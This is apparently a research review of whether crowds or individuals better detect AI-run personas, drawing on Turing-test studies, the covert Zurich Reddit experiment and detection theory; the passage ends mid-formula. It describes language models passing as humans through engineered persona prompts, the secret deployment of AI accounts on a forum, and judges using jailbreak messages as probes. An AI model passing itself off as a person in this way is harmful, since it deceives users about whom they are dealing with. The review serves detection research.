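# Whether Crowds Identify AI-Run Personas Better Than Individuals Over Long Interaction

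## What is being compared, and how success is measured

An AI-run persona is an online account that presents itself as a person while a language model, a program that generates text, writes its posts or replies. Computer scientists have spent more than a decade building software to detect automated accounts. There is less research on how well people can detect them, and on whether crowds do so better than individuals, especially after months of observation.

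Suppose one such account posts two hundred comments on a discussion forum over four months. A thousand people read at least one comment, and most read only one. About a dozen argue with the account more than once, and one reader goes through all two hundred comments. Perhaps that reader finds out that a model writes them. Or perhaps no single reader is ever sure, but sixty of the thousand faintly suspect it, and a count of those suspicions would have been enough to identify the account if anyone had collected them.

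Something close to this happened on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI-written accounts there. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, states that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The forum's moderators say they learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them (CMV Mod Team, *META*, 2025). But Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms, so silence in the threads does not prove that nobody had noticed anything.

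These accounts are AI-run personas because a model wrote their comments, even though a researcher read each one before it was posted. The older term "social bot" is looser. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, notes that the field never agreed on a definition and that many accounts mix automation with human intervention. A feed of earthquake alerts is a bot but not a persona, since it does not pass for a person. Someone who has a model polish her own posts is a borderline case.

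A judge is a person who decides whether an account, a post or a chat partner is human or AI. Pooling means combining judgments that people made separately into one verdict, by majority vote, by a moderator's count of private reports, or by a sum that gives some judges more weight. A discussing group is a set of people who talk with one another before they vote or agree on a verdict, such as users in a thread arguing over whether somebody is a chatbot. The two methods can be combined. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), for example, pooled the answers of small groups that had debated first.

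### Adding judges and adding posts

Over four months on a forum, the number of people who have formed a view of an account grows, and so does the amount of writing each of them can go on. If members then unmask the account as AI-run, either increase might have been enough without the other, so the result alone doesn't show that the crowd did better than an individual would have.

Forty judges who each read a different five of a persona's two hundred comments cover the same material as one judge who reads them all, but they don't have the same evidence. If comment 12 mentions a childhood in Leeds and comment 180 a childhood in Ohio, the single judge can catch the contradiction, but no way of combining the forty judges' votes can reveal it, because none of them saw both comments. However, the single judge may be bad at recognizing machine-written prose, or may suspect everybody, and reading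 another hundred comments won't necessarily correct that. With forty judges, such individual errors have some chance of cancelling out.

A forum's statistics don't readily show how many people judged an account or how long they interacted with it. Most readers never ask themselves whether an account is run by AI, so the number of readers overstates the number of judges. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, went through the logs of Botometer, a public service that scores Twitter accounts for signs of automation, and found that 85.3% of the accounts people checked there were checked exactly once. An account can also have a long record without any one reader having had long contact with it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, count 1,532 comments by 33 accounts on 1,515 threads in the archive of the Zurich experiment. That is about 46 comments per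 account, but someone who followed one thread would nearly always have seen only one comment. Reading an old record, however long, also differs from a conversation in which the judge can ask questions and see how the answers hold up.

### Better than which individual?

The claim that a crowd does better than one person is incomplete unless it specifies the person. The answer can differ depending on whether the crowd is compared with its average member, its best member, or an expert picked in advance.

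Suppose five judges vote on every account, four of them are right 60% of the time, the fifth is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The average judge is then right 66% of the time, and a majority vote is right about 79% of the time. The vote is 13 points more accurate than the average judge and 11 points less accurate than the best one. But a moderator who would rather rely on the best judge has to know who that is. If she picks the right person half the time and otherwise picks one of the other four, her chosen judge is right 75% of the time, which is worse than the vote. She needs to pick the best judge more than about 62% of the time to do better than the vote. These figures somewhat overstate the vote's accuracy, because real judges are prone to shared error, where many of them make the same mistake on the same account because they rely on the same cue or hold the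 same bias.

The average member is the easiest opponent. With numerical estimates the crowd cannot even lose, as *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out. Write *x* for each person's estimate, *m* for the mean of the estimates and *y* for the truth. Then

(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*x* − *y*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)²

and since the last term is never negative, the squared error of the mean can never exceed the average squared error of the individuals. A yes-or-no vote carries no such guarantee. Three judges who are right 60% of the time across five accounts can still vote the wrong way on three of the five, if their correct votes bunch together on the other two.

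Beating the average is also a weaker result than it sounds. In several experiments with laypeople that *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) revisits, a participant picked at random did better than the crowd between 15% and 38% of the time. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, give a definition that covers more than the average member. They call a crowd wise if

E[(*C* − *Y*)²] ≤ E[(*P* − *Y*)²]

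where *Y* is the true value, *C* the crowd's weighted average, and *P* the estimate of one member drawn by chance. The draw may favour skilled members, and the more it favours them, the closer *P* comes to a chosen expert.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012), in *Crowd IQ*, found that small crowds of similar ability outscored their own most intelligent member on an IQ test. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* found that radiologists' pooled judgments beat those of the best radiologist in their group. But *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* found that novices' pooled judgments remained far behind those of experts.

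### Recall, precision and the flagging threshold

Accuracy, the share of accounts that judges label correctly, is a poor measure of success because a judge can score well without finding any AI-run personas. If 10 of 100 accounts are AI-run, the base rate, or share of accounts that are AI-run, is 10%. (For social bots in general, Cresci cites estimates of 15% of active Twitter accounts in 2017 and 11% of Facebook accounts in 2019.) A judge who labels all 100 accounts human without examining them would be 90% accurate.

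If ten judges examine each account and vote, someone must set a flagging threshold, which is the number or share of votes needed to call an account AI-run. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Rule | AI-run accounts flagged (of 10) | Human accounts flagged (of 90) | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call every account human | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 90% |
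| Flag at 7 votes or more | 3 | 1 | 30% | 75% | 1% | 0.43 | 92% |
| Flag at 4 votes or more | 6 | 8 | 60% | 43% | 9% | 0.50 | 88% |
| Flag at 2 votes or more | 8 | 27 | 80% | 23% | 30% | 0.36 | 71% |
| Flag every account | 10 | 90 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 0.18 | 10% |

Recall is the share of AI-run accounts that the judges flag: with a threshold of four votes, 6 of 10. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are AI-run, here 6 of 14. The false positive rate is the share of human accounts that the judges wrongly flag, here 8 of 90. F1 folds recall and precision into one number, their harmonic mean:

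F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high.

With a threshold of four votes, the judges find six personas but score lower on accuracy than the judge who looked at nothing. Accuracy is highest at seven votes and F1 at four, so the best threshold depends on the measure. Neither measure accounts for what happens after a flag. Wrongly flagging eight people does serious harm if they are banned, but may not if a moderator only takes a second look. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) show in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that another threshold is often better than a simple majority when false alarms and misses are counted separately.

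A suspicious individual will show higher recall than a crowd with a strict threshold, but the difference may only reflect the individual's readiness to accuse. A fairer test would adjust the crowd's threshold until both wrongly flag the same share of human accounts, and then compare their recall.

Precision has a further complication, because it depends on the base rate as well as on the judges. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

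precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If the four-vote rule's recall and false positive rate stay fixed, its precision is 87% when half of all accounts are AI-run, 43% when 10% are, and 6% when 1% are. At 6%, about fifteen of every sixteen flagged accounts belong to real people. The judges are equally good at their task in all three cases, so a precision figure means little without the base rate. When the base rate is not obvious, it can be checked against the precision of a rule that flags every account, as in the last row of the table, because the two are equal. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 0.513 for a detector that flagged every account. About half of the scored accounts must therefore have been bots, although bots made up only 80 of the 305 accounts in the experiment.

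### The experiment that would answer the question

The direct test would use several hundred accounts whose authorship is certain, some AI-run and some human, each with two hundred posts. Researchers would randomly assign judges to see either five posts from an account or all two hundred, and each judge would record a verdict alone. The researchers would score the verdicts individually, then pool the same verdicts and score the result. This gives four conditions, with one judge or many seeing five posts or two hundred. For each number of posts, the crowd is made up of the same individuals it is compared with.

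The gain from pooling judgments at two hundred posts minus the gain at five shows whether a longer record helps crowds more than it helps individuals. The difference could well be negative, because a long record might make single judges so good that a vote adds little. The base rate of AI-run accounts has to be the same in every cell, and the researchers should fix the flagging threshold before they see the scores. They also need plenty of AI-run accounts, since with only ten, recall moves in steps of ten percentage points. Groups that discuss their judgments would need their own cells, as would judges who converse with the account.

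Judging an account from many posts takes a lot of reading. The median comment in the Zurich archive is 226 words long, so two hundred of them come to about 45,000 words, the length of a short novel, for a single account. That may be one reason why most existing studies cover only part of the grid. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tests individual judges on single posts. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) and *Human or Machine?* (2026) examine the effect of length, but on threads among several users and on spoken dialogues, and *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) studies live contact in timed group chats. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026), many judges look at one item, though the items are mostly images and videos and the judges can read one another's comments. La Gatta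 and colleagues come closest to having many judges read many posts, over five days on a purpose-built social network, but their participants reported whichever accounts they suspected, regardless of how many of an account's posts they had read.

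## How well one person can tell in a short exchange

In most experiments, individual judges chat for a few minutes and then give a verdict. These experiments derive from the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In it, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. This took longer than he expected, and no program passed convincingly until large language models appeared.

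### Ten million guesses, one judge each

The largest of these experiments was an online game by the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that over 1.5 million people played it in its first month. A player chatted for two minutes with an anonymous partner, who was either another player or a bot, and then guessed which it was. Messages were limited to 100 characters, and each side usually sent four or five. The bots ran on GPT-4 and other models of that year. Their instructions gave them names, jobs and temperaments, and some made deliberate spelling mistakes or left the chat when a player was offensive.

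Players were right in 68% of games overall, including 73% of games with a human partner and 60% of games with a bot. For detecting bots, this means a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 27%. The overall accuracy depends on the mix of partners, and these figures imply that roughly four in ten games were against bots. On a forum where 10% of accounts are AI-run, the same rates would give a precision of about 20%, so about four in five accusations would be against real people.

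Each of the game's ten million guesses was one player's verdict on one partner. No second player judged the same partner in the same chat, and even when two people talked to each other, each was judging a different person. The guesses therefore measure individual accuracy very precisely, but they can't be pooled into a crowd's judgment. The results are also dated, because the models behind the bots are several generations old.

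### What a persona prompt does

A player in that game had to compare the partner with a mental picture of how people chat. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) gave the judge a real person for comparison. Each judge held two text conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with a human and one with a machine, then said which was the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each played four rounds as judge and four as the human being judged. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

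The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA was included to check that the judges could catch an easy opponent. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
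| LLaMa-3.1 | persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both prompts, the instructions given to the model before the conversation, told it to convince the judge in a Turing test that it was human, and included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character, a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games. The character mostly answers in fewer than five words, leaves out apostrophes and final full stops, uses a little slang and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. With this character, GPT-4.5 went from 36% to 73%. Such short replies give a judge little evidence, and a model playing someone who claims to know little is less likely to give itself away by knowing too much.

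Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that worked best, so the 73% result reflects a strong combination rather than an average one. They tested GPT-4o only with the minimal prompt, so its 21% doesn't show how well it would have done with a persona.

When judges pick GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, they are right in 27%, far below the 50% expected if they saw no difference. They did notice a difference but interpreted it backwards, which makes this a clear case of shared error.

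Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue instead that accuracy below 50% is a sign of a badly run experiment. They point out that the judges earned no bonus for a right answer, switched between two roles, sent only a few messages and mistook ELIZA for the human in nearly a quarter of games. Carelessness is a fair worry, but it cannot explain why judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, because random guessing pulls every result towards 50%. If everyone who picked ELIZA was guessing, then 46% of judges were guessing, since half of all guesses are right by luck. The attentive judges would then have had to pick GPT-4.5 about 93% of the time for the overall figure to reach 73%. The objection is stronger where the result is just under 50%, as with LLaMa-3.1 and the undergraduates, because careless judges could hide some real ability in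 the others.

Rahimov and colleagues also ran two tests of their own. In the simple test, a judge chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the stricter one, judges had five minutes with a human and a machine side by side, had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and earned double pay for a correct answer. The model passed the simple test but failed the strict one. This is good evidence that the set-up matters, but the tests differed in too many ways to tell which change helped the judges. Moreover, every partner in the simple test was a bot, so a judge who suspected everyone would have scored perfectly.

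In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) addressed the complaint about time by running a 15-minute version that judges could not end early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 played the same 19-year-old persona. In 396 games with 205 participants from Prolific, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%. They exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute test but still did no better than chance against either language model. Prolific judges had picked LLaMa-3.1 65% of the time in the five-minute test, so the extra ten minutes may have helped a little, but a difference of that size could also be chance.

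### Newer models

The newest model in a published test of this kind appears to be GPT-5.2, which already has successors. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested it in Finland in May 2026. They expected the judges to tell it from a person because Finnish probably makes up only a small part of what such models learn from, everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language, and Finns use AI more than most Europeans do. Each of 36 judges typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and repeated this at least three times. They had no time limit, but the median judge stopped after five questions. Of the final verdicts, 47% were right, 44% were wrong and 8% were undecided. Only 33 verdicts were decided, so the true accuracy of such judges could be between about 35% and 67%, but nothing suggests that using Finnish helped them identify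 the model.

The Finnish test also provides evidence about how much help a model needs. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like", and his own results with the minimal prompt support this. But Segersven and Henttonen had GPT-5.2 write its own role prompt from the game description that the human players got. They added only an instruction to keep its answers about as long as the human's, which removed one cue that judges might have used.

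It should be harder for a machine to pass as someone the judge knows. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a system from ten years of one team member's private messages. Twenty of that person's friends and colleagues then chatted with both the person and the system for up to ten minutes, and 13 picked the right one. With only twenty judges, chance alone could easily produce that result. In ten further rounds, the system competed with the person's friends at imitating that person, and judges chose the system in seven. The rules held the judges back by setting a topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that nobody would simply ask about last year's birthday present.

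*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) was much larger, with 37 AI agents, 1,916 human judges and 72,191 tests. But conversation was only one of its six tasks, which also included captioning images and estimating colours.

### What the better judges do

The AI21 game is large enough to compare players by how they went about it. The recall and false positive rates below come from *Human or Not?*. The last column is a standard measure from signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell two things apart (sensitivity) from the amount of evidence the judge wants before raising an alarm (the criterion). Sensitivity is

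*d′* = *z*(recall) − *z*(false positive rate)

where *z* turns a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge who is only guessing has a *d′* of 0.

| Players | Recall | False positive rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 27% | 0.87 |
| Overly polite | 52.2% | 19.1% | 0.93 |
| Brought up social media trends | 55.4% | 20.3% | 0.97 |
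| Asked for things AI systems tend to refuse | 64.9% | 25.2% | 1.05 |
| Rude or vulgar | 63.6% | 23.8% | 1.06 |

The overly polite players caught fewer bots because they were more trusting. They also accused fewer people of being bots, and their sensitivity was slightly above average. Players who were rude, or who asked for offensive language or help with something illegal, caught more bots and accused fewer people. The differences are modest, and since players chose their own approach, the rude ones may have been better at spotting bots to begin with.

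Judges favor style over other cues, and it often misleads them. In San Diego, judges cited linguistic style more often than any other reason. When a player in the AI21 game commented on spelling, recall fell to 54.7%, presumably because players took a typo for proof of a human. In Finland, judges relied on style in 58 of 178 rounds of questions, and those rounds produced about twenty more wrong verdicts than right ones. One judge relied on a missing comma and a colloquial word form. Such details are easy to fake, and the 19-year-old's instructions specify them, including the use of apostrophes.

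Results for personal questions are mixed. Players who talked about opinions or relationships caught bots at the usual rate of 60%, and in San Diego, questions about human experiences were among the least effective. Models can draw on a great deal of writing about experiences such as falling in love. In Finland, however, judges who looked for signs of a person with memories, tastes and routines were right somewhat more often than wrong.

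In all three experiments, judges who probed for weaknesses specific to language models did better than average. Jones and Bergen found the highest accuracy among judges who typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as an order to ignore all earlier ones. In Finland, judges who relied on what they knew of language models' habits and limits did better than those who used any other approach, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. Few judges try this approach, which accounted for 14% of the Finnish rounds, while small talk appeared in 61% of the San Diego games. Jones and Bergen add that the tactic may not be what improves accuracy, since skilled judges may simply be more likely to think of it.

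In the San Diego tests, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy, although people who often use language models for writing have done far better at judging whole articles. Common ground between the judge and the human partner seems to have mattered more. The undergraduates were more accurate than the Prolific judges against every machine in the table, and Jones and Bergen suspect that the students could draw on shared knowledge of campus slang and local lunch spots. Even so, the students mistook GPT-4.5 for their fellow student in 69% of games.

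A judge's confidence is weak evidence of being right. The undergraduates' estimates of their own accuracy were somewhat related to their real accuracy, but the Prolific judges' estimates were not. One judge was 87% sure that A was the human because "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes," but A was GPT-4.5. In Finland, judges who had looked for a personal self were less confident than the others, even though this worked better than judging by style.

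### Profiles instead of chats

On social media, people mostly see a profile and a post or two, and can't question anybody. Kenny and colleagues (2022), in *Duped by Bots*, imitated this by showing 113 Americans 50 Twitter profiles and asking whether each belonged to a bot or a human. Two detection programs had rated half of the profiles as more like bots than humans. Participants had a modest ability to distinguish the two groups and leaned heavily towards answering "human", with a 76% probability of that answer for an average participant and an average profile.

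People who reported more experience with social media were worse at telling bots from humans. Kenny and colleagues suggest that such users may convince themselves that they can spot a bot because nothing ever proves them wrong. People who scored higher on a test of analytical reasoning did better. Participants were also more likely to call a persona a bot when its political views differed from their own. The experiment dates from 2020, before ordinary users had encountered chatbots that write like people. Nobody knew for certain which profiles were bots, so it measured participants' agreement with detection software.

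In a follow-up, *Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training*, Kenny and colleagues (2023) tested three kinds of help. A bot score from software improved people's judgments and reduced their overconfidence. A training video also worked, though somewhat less well. A warning about social bots had no effect, but these participants already knew their job was to look for bots, so warnings might still help on a real platform.

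### Suspicion without a question

All of these experiments share a limitation, which is that the participants knew they would be guessing who was human. In the San Diego tests, the judges also knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine, so they never had to become suspicious on their own. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* comes a little closer to ordinary life, because its 17 people and 19 language models met in chat rooms of four without knowing how many of the others were human.

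Forum readers have to wonder whether an account is AI-run before they try to judge it. Suppose, hypothetically, that one reader in twenty wonders this about an AI-run account, and that 60% of those readers judge correctly. Then 3% of all readers recognize it. The accuracy rate for such readers can't be taken from the AI21 game, where players have to guess about everybody. A reader who becomes suspicious without being asked has usually noticed something odd, and may be right more often than a player. But if the odd thing is only a political opinion the reader dislikes, the suspicion is weaker evidence. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a test that asks everyone the question.

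AI21's game also doesn't show how readily people accuse each other in ordinary conversation. A wrong guess in the game carries no penalty, and AI21's researchers warn that the setting made players more suspicious than usual. A forum user who calls a stranger a chatbot risks insulting a real person, and may keep quiet even when fairly sure.

The persona that did so well in San Diego also rarely wrote more than four words at a time, whereas the comments in the Zurich experiment ran to a couple of hundred. *A moral Turing test* used text more like the Zurich comments. Its participants read short justifications for moral and other choices, written by people or language models, and identified the source more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. Length and typos were among the cues that influenced their judgments.

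The tricks that worked best in the chats also require a partner who answers. Someone who only reads a thread can't send an account nonsense to see how it replies, and anyone who tries this is probably already suspicious.

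## What more posts and longer contact add

A reader who can't question an account can still read more of its posts. This helps more when each post contains more evidence and repeats less of what is in the others.

### How the evidence adds up

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining clues. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that an account is AI-run divided by the probability that it isn't. The reader starts from the base rate and multiplies the odds by one number for each post:

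odds after *n* posts = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

Each *L* is a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing such a post from a model divided by the probability of seeing it from a person. A ratio above 1 is evidence for an AI, and a ratio below 1 is evidence for a person. A post that is equally likely to come from either has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

Suppose 5% of a forum's accounts are AI-run, so the prior odds are 1 to 19, and an AI is 1.2 times as likely as a person to write each post on one account. The first post raises the probability that the account is AI-run from 5% to about 6%, which hardly anyone would notice. But 25 independent posts multiply the odds by 1.2²⁵, or about 95, and raise the probability to about 83%. With a base rate of 1%, the same 25 posts would raise it to only about 49%.

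This example makes detection look too easy, because every post in it points the same way. Suppose instead that the clue is a tidy closing sentence, which appears in 60% of AI posts and 50% of human ones. Each post with one multiplies the odds that the persona is AI-run by 1.2, and each post without one multiplies them by 0.8. In a typical run of 25 posts from an AI-run persona, 15 have the closing sentence and 10 don't. This multiplies the odds by only 1.65, which raises the reader's estimate that the persona is AI-run from 5% to 8%. A typical run of 200 posts would raise it to 75%, but chance would leave the estimate for roughly a third of such personas either below 15% or above 98%.

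### Why one persona's posts are not separate clues

Multiplying the ratios is only correct if the posts are independent, meaning that once we know whether a person or a model runs the account, one post would not help predict the next. Posts from real accounts aren't independent, because a persona's posts share one set of instructions and one character, and people have habits too. Someone who likes tidy closing sentences will keep writing them, and a reader who has noticed the habit learns little from seeing it again.

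In an extreme case, even an endless record of posts adds little evidence. Suppose AI-run accounts use the closing sentence in 60% of their posts, while half of all people use it in 40% of theirs and the other half in 60%. The human average is still 50%. After a thousand posts, a careful reader will know that a given account belongs to the 60% group. But that group contains every AI-run account and half of the human ones, so the whole record has a likelihood ratio of 2. The probability that the account is AI-run rises from 5% to just under 10%, and more posts won't raise it further.

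The table shows how much the answer for 25 posts depends on such assumptions, starting from 5% each time.

| The 25 posts | Odds multiplied by | Probability of AI |
|---|---|---|
| All point to an AI and are independent | 95 | 83% |
| All point to an AI, but overlap so much that they are worth five independent posts | 2.5 | 12% |
| 15 have the clue and 10 don't, and they are independent | 1.65 | 8% |
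| All repeat a single clue | 1.2 | 6% |

Multiple posts can also help the reader by revealing contradictions, as when a persona claims childhoods in both Leeds and Ohio. Sameness can be a clue too. In *The Collective Turing Test*, about a fifth of the most accurate participants said that the AI-written users lacked personality or agreed with each other too much, and 14% mentioned repetitive language. These signs are hard to see in a single comment. A long record therefore helps a reader who compares the posts much more than one who reacts to the same trait every time it appears.

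### The best possible detector

Computer scientists have worked out how well an ideal detector could do. The central quantity is the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine writing. It is 0 if people and the model produce every possible text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the standard result for equal numbers of human and machine texts:

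smallest possible error rate = ½ (1 − TV)

If people and the model differ only in the closing sentence, the distance for a single post is 0.1, the difference between 60% and 50%. The best possible detector would then misclassify about 45% of single posts.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a related ceiling. They used the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For any detector,

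AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At a distance of 0.1 this is about 0.6, so it seems unlikely that anyone could recognize a model that writes much like a person.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that this is too pessimistic when the detector has more than one text. Their motivating example is a Twitter account, where a judge can collect many posts. If the posts are independent, the distance between *n* human posts and *n* machine posts is roughly

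TV(*n*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*nI*)

where *I*, the Chernoff information, measures how different the two kinds of writing are and is above zero whenever they differ at all. So the distance approaches 1 as posts accumulate, and detection eventually succeeds unless the two distributions are identical. To reach an AUROC of ε, the number of posts required is of the order of

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

where δ is the distance for a single post. If a new model halves that distance, a detector needs about four times as many posts. (The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) calls this growth exponential, but the formula has only a square.) In the example of the closing sentence, with equal numbers of human and AI-run accounts, the best possible detector is right about 55% of the time after one post, 69% after 25 and 92% after 200.

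Schnell points out that the two results are compatible. The ceiling on detection falls as machine writing gets closer to human writing, and additional posts let a detector use whatever difference remains.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested detection software. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two texts at a time instead of one. Ready-made detectors went from around 50% to 90% as the texts got longer. Paraphrasing the machine texts with another program lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped. These experiments did not test human readers. The material was largely news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs set against continuations by models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, and none of it was the record of a single account.

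That difference matters because the 92% above assumes that all human accounts use the closing sentence equally often. With the two kinds of people from the earlier example, the best detector's accuracy would level off at 75%, no matter how many posts it had. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for texts that depend on one another, which they describe as blocks of sentences on the same topic. The number of texts it requires grows with the size of the blocks and the strength of the dependence inside them. But if a whole account is one block, that number keeps growing as posts are added, so the theorem can't show that any number of posts would be enough.

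Schnell argues that more text can never make the best possible classifier worse, but that its error is not guaranteed to fall to zero without further assumptions about how human and machine texts differ. He also objects to treating "human writing" as one thing. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist working in a second language all write very differently, and a model's output changes with its version and its instructions. Someone judging an account has to distinguish the persona from every sort of person who might plausibly write that way.

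### Why readers fall short of the limit

The ideal detector knows exactly how often people and models write each kind of post. A human reader has to guess, and if the guess is wrong, reading more posts makes the error larger. Suppose a reader believes that typos are a sign of a real person, but the persona's instructions call for typos. If she treats each post as 1.2 times as likely to come from a person as from a model, then after 25 posts her estimate of the chance that the persona is AI-run falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 1,800. The San Diego judges who took GPT-4.5's casual style for a human one might likewise have become more confident with every message.

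Readers also forget and skim, and they may treat each repetition of the same habit as new evidence. Practice does not necessarily help either. Participants on La Gatta and colleagues' purpose-built network showed no learning over five days, although schoolchildren in another study improved with repeated play.

### Tests of length

If longer conversations help, judges should do better in tests without a time limit. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, described in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Each judge used two laptops, one connected to a person and the other to OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and could type for as long as they liked. Judges took about 14 minutes on average and identified the machine in 36 of 37 games.

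Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers have reported machines passing the Turing test. But Jones and Bergen's judges had 15 minutes, about as long as the average game in the Canterbury study, and were right only 41% of the time against GPT-5.

| | Temtsin and colleagues | Jones and Bergen, long version |
|---|---|---|
| Time | no limit, 14 minutes on average | 15 minutes, fixed |
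| Model | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-5 |
| Instructions to the model | a Canterbury student who uses formal language, up to two sentences and some grammatical errors | an introverted 19-year-old who mostly writes fewer than five words |
| Judges | students and others at one university, in a supervised room | paid participants online |
| Judge right | 97% | 41% |

The two tests were nearly equal in length, so time can't explain the gap of 56 percentage points between them, but any of the other differences might. GPT-4-Turbo is the older model and was instructed to use formal language, which many judges associate with machines. The Canterbury judges were also from the same university as their human partners, so they had common ground.

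Temtsin and colleagues found no significant effect of duration on accuracy, but this is weak evidence that time makes no difference. Judges made only one mistake in the games against the computer, so accuracy there barely varied. In a second set of 37 games, a man pretended to be a woman. Those games took longer, 24 minutes on average, and judges were right in only 16 of them. Judges were right in all four of the experiment's games that ended within five minutes. But judges decided when to stop, and those who found the choice hard probably kept going, which would make long games look less accurate even if extra time helped.

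An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding how much each judge sees, as *The Collective Turing Test* did with Reddit threads. Its 203 participants saw a real discussion next to an AI-written one with the same structure and similar comment lengths, and had to pick the human one. They saw the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments of each. They were right in 61% of 1,205 judgments (66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama 3).

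The researchers predicted that longer threads would be easier, but they found no significant overall effect of length (*p* = 0.36). Only the eight-comment threads produced significantly better results than single comments, and accuracy fell back towards chance at 16 comments. Eight comments may be enough to show a pattern, and people may get bored by 16. The eight-comment result could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared five lengths with the single comment. If length made no difference, at least one of those comparisons would come out significant nearly a quarter of the time.

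The researchers in this experiment started a fresh copy of the model for every comment, so a longer thread did not mean more posts by the same persona. They gave each copy the discussion so far and asked it to reply as a Reddit user, but gave it no character. An invented user who appeared twice had no biography to contradict, so participants had little opportunity to find the kind of evidence that a long personal record can contain.

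The speech test in *Human or Machine?* covers a narrower range of lengths. Its 397 participants made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker in a recorded conversation was a human or a machine. Almost all the recordings lasted between 20 and 60 seconds. The researchers found no significant trend in accuracy with length for human conversations, conversations with a speech system, or scripts read by synthetic voices. Listeners correctly identified the speech systems 77% of the time in recordings of 25 to 30 seconds, 86% at 35 to 40 seconds and 79% at 55 to 60 seconds.

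Listeners in that test probably recognized the machines by their voices. Stiff rhythm and flat emotion are audible within a few seconds, whereas the systems were close to human level at remembering what had been said and staying logical, so another half minute offered few new clues. Familiarity with AI made more difference than length did. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, and those least familiar were right 64% of the time. These results don't show how well people would identify AI over months of text.

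Both experiments also measured passive reading, which is a different thing from a long conversation. Schnell expresses the difference with the same formula as before. If π is a strategy for asking questions, the smallest possible error after using it is

½ [1 − TV(*P*ₕ^π, *P*ₐ^π)]

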